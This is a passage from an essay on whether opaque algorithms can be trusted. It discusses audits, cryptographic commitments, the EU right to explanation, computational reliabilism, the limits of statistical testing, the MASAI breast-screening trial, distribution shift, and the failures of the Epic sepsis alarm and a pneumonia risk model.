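| Past scores and outcomes | Measure error rates, overall and by group | Why the errors occur |
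| Permission to run the system on cases she chooses | Change one fact and see whether the score changes | Behaviour on cases she did not think to try |
| The formula or code, and the data behind it | Check which facts count, and look for faults in the data | Whether the owner uses this version in practice |

ProPublica had only the first kind of access and still discovered a great deal. Hospitals used the same kind of evidence to test a proprietary sepsis alarm sold by Epic. With the second kind, ProPublica and Rudin could have entered the same defendant's details with different ages and seen how the score changed, which would have directly resolved their disagreement about age.

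An owner can still deceive an auditor who has full access. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An owner might likewise show the auditor one formula and apply another, or make exceptions for favoured customers. Auditors who depend on the owner for their fees also have a reason to be less thorough.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

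*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to detect whether an agency has switched its rule. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to the rule. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the rule and prevents the agency from changing it later without detection. The agency then proves that each decision followed from the committed rule.

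A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a lender adds 3 points to an applicant's risk score for each late payment and 2 for each earlier refusal, and wants to keep these weights secret. It picks a secret random number for each weight, say 7 and 1. It then publishes the remainder after dividing each of these products by 23:

- late payments: 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496, remainder **16**
- refusals: 2² × 3¹ = 12, remainder **12**.

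The first exponent in each product is the weight and the second is the random number. The published 16 does not reveal the weight, because a different weight with a different random number could also have produced it.

An applicant with two late payments and one refusal should score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The lender tells her this score and the matching combination of its random numbers, 7 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 15. She can now do two calculations, again keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

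- from the published numbers and her own record: 16² × 12, remainder 13
- from what the lender told her: 2⁸ × 3¹⁵, remainder 13.

They match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the lender had secretly counted each late payment as 5 points, her score would have been 12, and 2¹² × 3¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 1. She would know something was wrong without having seen the weights.

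With numbers this small, the lender could easily find a false random number that made the sums match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with them. In the toy version, two applicants with different records could also pool their scores and solve for both weights. Kroll and colleagues therefore rely on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show that a decision followed from the sealed rule without revealing anything else. If a court later orders the lender to open the envelope, the judge will know that the rule inside is the one the lender used.

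The method can prove that an owner applied the same rule to everyone, but not that the rule is fair. The Dutch tax authority could have sealed a model that used nationality, applied it identically to every parent and passed the check. The proof also can't show that the applicant's record is correct. It is most useful as a supplement to an audit, because it shows that the rule the auditor examined is the one that produced the decisions people received.

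### Legal rights to an explanation

European law now gives some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, and a trade secret doesn't automatically override that right. The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how the assessment worked, the firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The disclosure therefore left her worse informed, which is the problem O'Neill describes.

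The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The court suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. Such a statement might not reveal that the whole scoring method was poor.

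A firm that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Having an authority or court inspect the information on the person's behalf would have answered Loomis's complaint better than a list of warnings did. But the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably would not apply when a judge weighs a score along with other factors. Separate EU rules also govern data in criminal cases.

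The EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. Its Article 86 covers decisions that people make using output from certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, welfare and criminal justice. Someone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but the right is of little use until the rules that identify the systems it covers take effect.

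## Can a record of reliability justify trust without transparency?

A legal right to an explanation is most useful to people who cannot test a system themselves. If others have tested it well, the results may be enough to justify trust. People who hold this view often compare algorithms with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century without anyone being sure why it helps. The ethicist Alex John London used both examples in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019) to argue that doctors should care more about whether an algorithm works than about how it works.

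London's warning that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" has become well known, partly because opponents quote it, including Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Suppose an opaque program misses 5% of cancers and an interpretable one misses 8%. A hospital that sees 1,000 cancers a year would miss 30 more of them by choosing the interpretable program. London would allow this choice if there were concrete assurance of other benefits to patients that made up for the loss, so people who prefer the less accurate model have to show what those benefits are.

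### What a drug trial establishes

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, examine how far the comparison between AI and medicine holds. Doctors often know that a drug is associated with recovery without having a theory that predicts this or knowing the mechanism. Machine learning systems also rely on associations, without a predictive theory or a known mechanism. Clinical trials don't remove these weaknesses, but they establish when a drug works, which makes it safe enough to use.

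Researchers vary the dose of lithium, the timing and the kind of patient until they know which combination gives the best balance of benefit and risk, and where the benefit ends. From these results, a doctor learns what outcome a particular dose tends to produce in a particular kind of patient, and then judges whether her own patient is similar enough.

Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to compile the same kind of record for an algorithm. It would cover the algorithm's intended purpose, the circumstances in which the developers built and tested it, and its performance, including for subgroups of patients. A hospital could use the record to judge separately whether the algorithm is reliable where its developers tested it and whether it will be reliable somewhere new.

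Trials work for drugs, which gives us reason to try something similar with algorithms but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. One difference is that aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, while a company can change a program overnight, so a program's good record may belong to a version that nobody uses any more.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument needs an account of why good results justify belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed one in the 1970s called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too.

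Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations and called their view computational reliabilism. On this view, if a researcher believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified, even though nobody could check every step. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the view to machine learning.

Durán calls this justification "external" to the algorithm. A reliabilist looks at how people designed, tested and used the algorithm, whereas internal justification requires tracing how it got from input to output. Reliability here is a tendency to give correct results, and a track record is only evidence of that tendency. A program that got 20 easy cases right has a perfect record, but it may do badly on hard ones.

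Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether different models give the same result.
- **History.** Earlier uses of the method succeeded or failed.
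- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the method and its results make sense.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic, and they give more weight to verification and validation. But they offer no way to measure how strong each source is, so two people could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

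In a later version, Durán sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, fit with scientific practice, and scrutiny by a community. Scientists trust microscopes for much the same reasons. The makers rely on the laws of optics, the users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can challenge what the users report.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) prefer reliability to transparency as a basis for trust. They argue that transparency only moves the problem of opacity, because the method that produces a heatmap or another post-hoc explanation may be just as opaque as the algorithm it explains.

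The objection doesn't affect interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. Reliabilism has its own regress. Durán and Formanek require the sources of evidence to be reliable too, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends. In practice, it usually ends at methods such as arithmetic or biopsy, which have proved reliable in so many other uses that few people ask for more evidence.

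### Shen's ladder

Shen reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much access to a model a person needs to decide whether to trust it, and answers with a four-level ladder of access.

| Level | Access | A question the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows of the model but can run it only to a limited extent | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
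| 2 | Can run it at will but not see inside | How well does it do on a given task and set of data? |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

Shen claims that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient, while interpretability is neither. For Shen, trust depends on a supply of "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs evidence with a conclusion about how the model will behave. For example, a good test result at hospital A supports the conclusion that the model works for patients like hospital A's, but not that it works at hospital B. Shen says this mistaken inference was common with early medical models.

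Shen argues that being able to run a model on any data is sufficient for trust, because trusting a model means expecting it to behave in a certain way, and running it shows how it behaves. But the tester also needs the right answers to check the model's outputs. The maker of Allix5, the mammogram program, can run it on any number of images, but to score the results, the maker must know which women developed cancer over the next five years.

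No one can test a model on every possible input. A questionnaire with 137 yes-or-no questions, the number of questions COMPAS uses, has 2¹³⁷ possible sets of answers, or about 1.7 × 10⁴¹. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁴ years. So testers have to choose a sample and then judge whether future cases will resemble it.

Shen accepts much of this, and says that level 2 is sufficient "in principle" but may take enormous effort in practice. Seeing inside the model can help here. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoon next to it. Someone who knows this can predict, without collecting new photographs, that the classifier will be less accurate on sauce without a spoon. Shen counts such warnings among the benefits of interpretability, although knowing that a model uses sensible features is much weaker evidence that it will do well.

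The claim that level 2 is necessary has a different weakness. Shen concedes that inspection can be enough when both the model and the task are simple. More importantly, people can get evidence of behaviour without running the system. Someone with ten years of a forecaster's daily predictions and the matching weather records could judge the forecasts well, and ProPublica assessed COMPAS from old scores and arrests. For complex systems, then, evidence of behaviour is necessary, but people don't need to be able to run the system at will. This weaker claim still contradicts Kim, because an expert can find the evidence persuasive without knowing how the system works.

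### Reliable at what?

An algorithm is reliable only for some class of cases, and choosing that class is harder than it sounds. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket left its course, broke up and destroyed itself. The software had tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity that was larger than 32,767, the most its format could hold. Because the software was reliable for Ariane 4 flights but failed on this one, the question of whether it was reliable for "rocket flights" has no useful answer.

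Every output belongs to many classes at once, and a program's success rate may differ between them. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the generality problem. Suppose a program is right for 96% of patients under 70 and 76% of older ones. If a fifth of patients are 70 or over, it is right for 92% overall. A doctor with a patient of 75 should use the lower figure. But the patient is also a woman, a smoker and left-handed, and each further detail narrows the class and leaves fewer past cases to count. The narrowest class contains only her, so the program's success rate in that class is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which.

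No formula picks out the correct class. A sensible doctor uses the narrowest one that still has a decent number of cases, and ignores differences that are unlikely to matter, such as left-handedness. Ratti and Zuchowski's record would help by showing which patients the developers tested the system on. But it may not show which differences matter, and she may need to know something about how the system works to judge that.

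They give the example of a program that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as a cough, a fever and a lost sense of smell. If the virus mutates and some of these symptoms become less common, someone who knows which symptoms the program uses can expect it to become less accurate, while someone who has only its record must wait for the mistakes. Transparency therefore helps people judge which conditions a good record applies to, even if they think the record is what justifies trust.

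### A classifier that should not convince anyone

Durán's test case is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. To check that this was not an accident of training, they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs.

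Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still were not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal. The network's categories had no connection to what researchers know about crime, and its accuracy showed at most that it sorted these photographs well.

The generality problem gives a more direct reason for doubt. For simplicity, we can assume the network is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. About 39% of the people in the photographs were criminals, so roughly 93% of those it flagged would be criminals. If it were used on 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals, it would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the others, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. Even though its error rates are the same in both groups, someone who trusted its flags would usually be right about the people in the photographs but usually wrong about the larger group.

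Durán's appeal to criminology needs some care. If an algorithm had to fit an established explanation, the same standard would have ruled out London's best examples, aspirin and lithium, which worked before anyone could explain how. It is better to treat fit with existing knowledge as evidence of whether a good result will last. A surprising result that conflicts with what researchers know needs more testing than one that only goes beyond it.

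### Must the user know that it is reliable?

The simplest form of process reliabilism implies that a doctor who trusts an excellent program only for its polished interface is as justified as one who has read the trials, because both beliefs come from a reliable process. But the first doctor seems less justified than that, and Jacovi and colleagues would call that doctor's trust unwarranted.

Durán and Formanek avoid this result by requiring that a researcher who claims the methods used to test a simulation are reliable be able to give reasons, though she can rely on the simulation without inspecting its steps. Their view is therefore less external than it first appears, since it combines a fact about the algorithm with a demand on the people who vouch for it.

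Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, also count the user as part of the process. They describe a robot that helps police explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that there is certainly a door. A developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Because the officer will be wrong more often than the developer when reading the same output, a program that is reliable for experts may not be reliable for beginners.

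The officer cannot realistically investigate the robot, which may contain code from hundreds of developers. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users and members of the public need certification by an independent body. This is a reasonable division of labour, and the patient already relies on the FDA in the same way. The certifier still needs reasons to trust the robot.

They also point out that computational reliabilism gives no threshold for how often a system must be right. The threshold should depend on the stakes, so accuracy that is good enough for sorting holiday photographs may be far too low in a bomb laboratory.

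Paul Humphreys raises a related objection to reliabilism. He thinks we may have to stop calling a face-recognition program with an excellent record reliable if it places one innocent person at a crime scene, even though the error hardly changes its success rate. Durán, who defends reliabilism, replies that such an error occurs when one of the reliability indicators is missing, incorrect or inadequate, and he proposes conditions for suspending or revising our judgement of the algorithm.

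A success rate counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do. Suppose one program makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, each costing £100, and another makes only one error in 1,000 cases, costing £10,000. The second has the better record but does ten times as much damage. A reliabilist can accept this by including the severity of errors in the description of what the system must do.

### The transparency that the evidence requires

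Some of the evidence for computational reliabilism is hard to collect without knowing how people built the system, even though the approach is meant to work without transparency. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study that claimed to detect 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. The researchers had treated 7.2% of the genetic sequences as non-human because they did not match the standard human genome. But cancer cells mutate heavily, so human sequences from a tumour may not match it either. Microbe databases also contain many mislabelled human sequences.

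In 2023, other scientists showed that these problems invalidated the results. One clue was that some of the supposed cancer microbes live in extreme environments and had never been found in people. The critics could not have found the problems from the accuracy figure alone. They needed to know where the data came from and which microbes the system was using, though they did not have to follow its calculations.

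A reliabilist can accept this, because describing the data is much easier than explaining why one patient received one result. Such a description is still a form of transparency, since it gives information about how the system works. Schmidt and Blatt likewise conclude that the four sources of evidence reduce the need for transparency without removing it, and they doubt that reliability alone is enough in every sensitive use. Reliabilism is best understood as requiring transparency about how people made and tested a system, at least to somebody independent of its maker.

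### From accurate outputs to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues agree that the comparison with drugs shows that opaque systems should not be banned outright. Their main objection is that a program may diagnose better than doctors and still not benefit patients, because doctors ignore it or misread its results. They cite research suggesting that people are more likely to reject advice from an algorithm that seems opaque.

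A less accurate program could do more good if doctors accept its corrections more often. Suppose doctors get 20 of every 100 diagnoses wrong. An opaque program would catch 12 of those errors, but if the doctors accept a quarter of its corrections, three patients benefit. An interpretable program would catch eight, but if the doctors accept three quarters of its corrections, six patients benefit. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if the doctors' preference for interpretable programs were a prejudice, designers would have reason to accommodate it.

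This could happen, but whether it does is an empirical question. The argument fits the breast radiologists who ignored their unexplained tool, but not the chest radiologists who relied on theirs. In Jabbour's trial, a reasonably accurate model improved clinicians' diagnoses with or without heatmaps. The calculation above also leaves out the fact that an interpretable program can lead doctors to accept more of its errors.

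The objection is a reason to test algorithms the way London's comparison implies. Trials of lithium measure what happens to patients, so trials of an algorithm should measure what happens to patients whose doctors use it. Such a trial could compare an opaque program with an interpretable one. If the opaque one led to better health, Hatherley and colleagues would lose their main reason for preferring the interpretable one.

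Ferrario and colleagues make a similar move by judging the reliability of the person and the system together. They are interested in *complementarity*, which occurs when the two make fewer errors together than either does alone:

error(together) < the smaller of error(person) and error(AI).

They regard past complementarity as evidence that a patient or regulator can use when deciding whether to accept a joint result, but it is not proof. If a doctor and a program are each right 52% of the time alone and 55% of the time together, they are complementary but still nearly useless. If the program is perfect, no doctor can improve on it, so the pair is not complementary even if it never errs.

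In practice, nobody can measure complementarity until the right answers are known, which is too late for the patient being treated. Results can also improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report what the gain requires, since a small improvement may not justify much longer consultations. The evidence they ask for is more relevant to a patient than the program's own score, but it is harder to collect because a new version of the program or a change in the doctors' habits can make it outdated.

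### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

Scientists often use colleagues' results they cannot check. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque systems do not fit the usual account of why this is acceptable. On that account, which began with Hardwig, scientists have to trust one another to be honest and careful. This trust can be rational because colleagues are accountable, and a scientist who invents data can lose her reputation.

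Scientists can rely on instruments they don't understand as long as somebody else does. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she can trust the engineers who do. With many machine learning systems, not even the developers know how the results are reached. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for such a system, so the chain of trust breaks. Durán and Formanek explain how scientists can rely on the system, but in Koskinen's view they don't address who is responsible for it.

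A drug's maker can be responsible for it without knowing how it works. The maker has to run proper trials, report them honestly and warn doctors about side effects, and it can be blamed if it does not. Developers can likewise answer for how they tested a system and what they claimed about it. This provides a chain of accountable people, although they vouch for evidence of the system's reliability rather than for every step of its calculation.

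Koskinen raises another worry, which this reply only partly answers. Instruments can have value judgements built into them, such as how many healthy people to alarm to find one who is ill. A trained network may contain judgements that nobody made or noticed. Testing can reveal them by measuring errors for different groups. Whoever then decides to use the system becomes responsible for accepting them, but cannot knowingly accept a trade-off that the tests did not reveal.

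### Are human experts any less opaque?

Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether we apply a double standard to algorithms and people. Like Lipton, they pointed out that the reasons people give may not be their real ones. If a colleague's record and stated reasons are enough to earn a doctor's trust, the doctor should not need to see the inner workings of an algorithm with an equally good record.

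Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right, meaning that we should sometimes require more transparency from algorithms than from people. They applied this argument to automated transport.

There are at least two good reasons to treat a doctor's good record differently from a program's. First, we know much more about how people fail. Koskinen describes an experiment in which researchers printed a small, brightly coloured sticker that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. No radiologist would make that mistake. We can therefore infer more from a doctor's good record about how she will handle an unusual case than we could from the same record for a program. Second, one doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, but a fault in a popular program affects patients in every hospital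 that uses it.

These are reasons to demand more evidence from algorithms, but transparency is only one way to provide it. Testing is another, and testers can try many more unusual cases on a program than on a doctor. The double-standard argument therefore succeeds against anyone who rejects algorithms just for being opaque, but it doesn't show that a doctor and a program with the same track record deserve the same trust.

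### When someone is owed a reason

Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief that a diagnosis is correct, but they don't claim that it settles what she should do. Treatment also depends on what the patient wants, and she can take those wishes into account without knowing how the program works, as she can with a score from Allix5.

Shen notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that deny someone credit to identify the main factors that affected the person's score. Suppose a lender instead told a rejected applicant only that its model was right about 95% of applicants. This might be true, and it might justify the lender's confidence, but it would give her nothing to correct or improve.

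Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how someone reached a judgement from a justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. If a model refuses a woman a loan, its record of reliability offers some justification for refusing people like her, but it doesn't explain which facts about her led to the refusal. A better record wouldn't explain that either. Even if the model had never been wrong, the lender would have to find out whether it had counted a debt she had already repaid.

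## How much testing is enough, and when does it mislead?

A good record justifies trust in a system only if it contains enough cases and those cases resemble the ones the system will handle. Simple mathematics shows that these conditions are hard to meet for systems that must almost never fail and for small groups of patients. Some faults stay hidden however many cases testers add, because the test measures the wrong thing.

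### The rule of three

Suppose a program has made no serious error in *n* independent cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. To find it, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

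To show that a program's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases with no errors, because the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If a group forms 1% of the patients, only 300 of those cases come from it, so the bound for that group is 3/300, or 1%. A program could therefore pass the whole test with an error rate for that group up to a hundred times the overall bound. Giving the group the same assurance would take 30,000 cases from its own members. If the program makes a single error in the test, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and testers would need about 47,000 cases.

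The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but ten scans of the same patient are not. It also assumes that testers can recognise errors, and the radiologists who doubted the labels used to test their tools had reason to question that second assumption.

Some statisticians think the rule wastes information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when no failure has occurred, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" about using it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the rule's pessimism. Suppose a system has ten parts and all ten have worked in the same 3,000 cases. Adding their ten bounds of 0.1% gives 1%, but the whole system also had no failures in those 3,000 cases, so its bound is 0.1%.

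These are fair criticisms, and they give transparency a role in testing. Someone who knows that a program consists of five short rules has less reason to worry about a rare failure than someone who knows only that it has a billion settings. But they have to be right about the program, because a long test with few failures may not correct a mistaken belief.

### Systems that must almost never fail

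The usual requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that software met such a standard. For an observer who starts out with no relevant knowledge, they calculate that if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

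*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. To have even odds that a program will run for another billion hours without failing, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that might close the gap, such as a company's record with earlier products. If all *n* products made by the same method met the requirement, the expected chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes there is still about an 8% chance that it won't. Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use a vote among the versions to decide the output. But different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so this helps much less than it would if they failed independently.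 Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Computers have since become much cheaper, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that this raises the limit, but point out that people then have reason to doubt the simulator and the program that checks whether each result is right. They also say they did not set a fixed limit for all software. How much anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing.

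Doshi-Velez and Kim gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that people trust without an explanation. It has a long record of use, but people had to rely on it before that record existed. Regulators accepted evidence about how engineers had built and checked such systems, which is a kind of transparency.

Most medical programs have an easier standard to meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons are known to fail quite often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A program that replaces people only has to do better than they do, and a trial of practical size can sometimes show that it does.

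### A successful trial in Sweden

MASAI is the largest such trial of AI in breast screening. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one supported by AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

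The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
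| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it passed narrowly. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference, which the news site ecancer reported as a 12% reduction, amounts to roughly 82 women with AI against 93 without, and chance could easily produce it.

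The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. It comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, about 340 with the AI and 260 without it, based on the published percentages. If the AI had done no more than prevent the 11 or so interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 76%. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis, which found that the AI also cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

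MASAI is still very good evidence for relying on an opaque system. It tested the radiologists and the AI together, on ordinary patients, and measured which cancers they missed. Nobody had to know how the AI arrived at a score. The comparison with drugs calls for this sort of evidence. As with a drug trial, the results apply only to women like those who took part.

### How much a change of population can matter

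Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which people tested a system and those on which they use it. There is a limit to how much damage it can do. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of cases of type *x* in the test and *Q*(*x*) their share in use, where the type includes everything relevant about the case, including the right answer. If the system is wrong in a share *e*(*x*) of cases of that type, then

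error in use − test error = Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) *e*(*x*).

This difference is largest if the system is always wrong on the types that have become more common and never wrong on the others. It then equals the total of all the increases in share, which is called the total variation distance between the two populations:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The half is there because every increase in one type's share means an equal decrease elsewhere, and the sum counts both. The distance runs from 0, when the populations are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. So

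error in use ≤ test error + TV(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose a company tests a program on one population and a hospital with older patients buys it.

| Age | Share in the test | Share at the hospital | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 60% | 40% | 2% |
| 60 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 6% |
| 80 and over | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The test error is 5%. The distance is half of 20 + 0 + 20 percentage points, or 20 points, so the error at the hospital can't exceed 25%. This bound is higher than the actual error of 8.6% because it allows for the worst pattern of errors. A hospital that knew the error rates by age could have calculated the 8.6%. But if the test had included nobody over 80, there would be no error rate for that group, and the hospital could rule out very little.

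### Networks that recognise the hospital

The bound is of little use for images. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell, more than 99.9% of the time, whether a chest X-ray came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York or the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The total variation distance between the two sets of images is therefore almost 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is no more than about 100%.

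The difference between the hospitals also meant that the network could score well by identifying where an X-ray came from instead of detecting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would reach an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia reached 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

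Researchers call this shortcut learning. A network picks up whatever pattern predicts the label in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. A larger test at the same two hospitals would only have confirmed the misleading figure, because the shortcut worked there. A test at a third hospital revealed the drop in performance.

Knowing which features a network uses would also have helped. An output can change only if something the system uses changes, so the bound still holds if *x* describes just those features and the right answer. If a network used only the lungs, and pneumonia looked the same in both hospitals, differences between their X-ray machines would not matter. Someone who knew this could apply the same test results much more widely. But it is difficult to find out, since a heatmap may not reliably show what a network uses.

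### A sepsis alarm that failed outside

Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold hundreds of American hospitals an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

In the setting studied, the alarm missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and sounded in 18% of all stays. In 1,000 stays, that is about 180 alarms, of which only about 22, or one in eight, were for patients with sepsis.

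Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. A 2024 study at Michigan by Fahad Kamran and colleagues suggests a more serious reason. The alarm's AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for patients with suspected sepsis. The alarm was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it was much less accurate before then, when a warning would have been more useful.

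Neither study required access to Epic's formula. Researchers found the problem by testing the alarm in a new place and by asking when a correct prediction would have been useful. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the alarm before any independent researcher published such a test, and because Epic kept the formula secret, outsiders had no earlier warning of what the alarm might be relying on.

### The asthma error

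Testing at more hospitals would probably not have exposed the flaw in the model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Hospitals everywhere tend to treat these patients urgently, so their records would have shown the same pattern.

According to a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, researchers in the 1990s trained several models on the same patient records to help decide who needed hospital care. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. People found the error because another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

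The researchers assumed the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about other errors of this kind that nobody had noticed, so they chose to use logistic regression with patients despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each patient feature and terms for some pairs of features. On the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It also learned to assign a lower risk to patients with asthma, but a doctor could see the asthma term and remove it.

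No test on old records could have counted this as an error, because the prediction was correct for patients who received urgent care. A hospital that used the prediction to withhold that care would have caused a distribution shift by changing the population. A randomised trial might have revealed the problem, but only through patients' deaths.

Reading the model was not enough either, because the reader also had to know how hospitals treat asthma. Someone without medical training might have accepted the asthma rule as an odd but well-supported discovery.

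### Updates that make the evidence out of date

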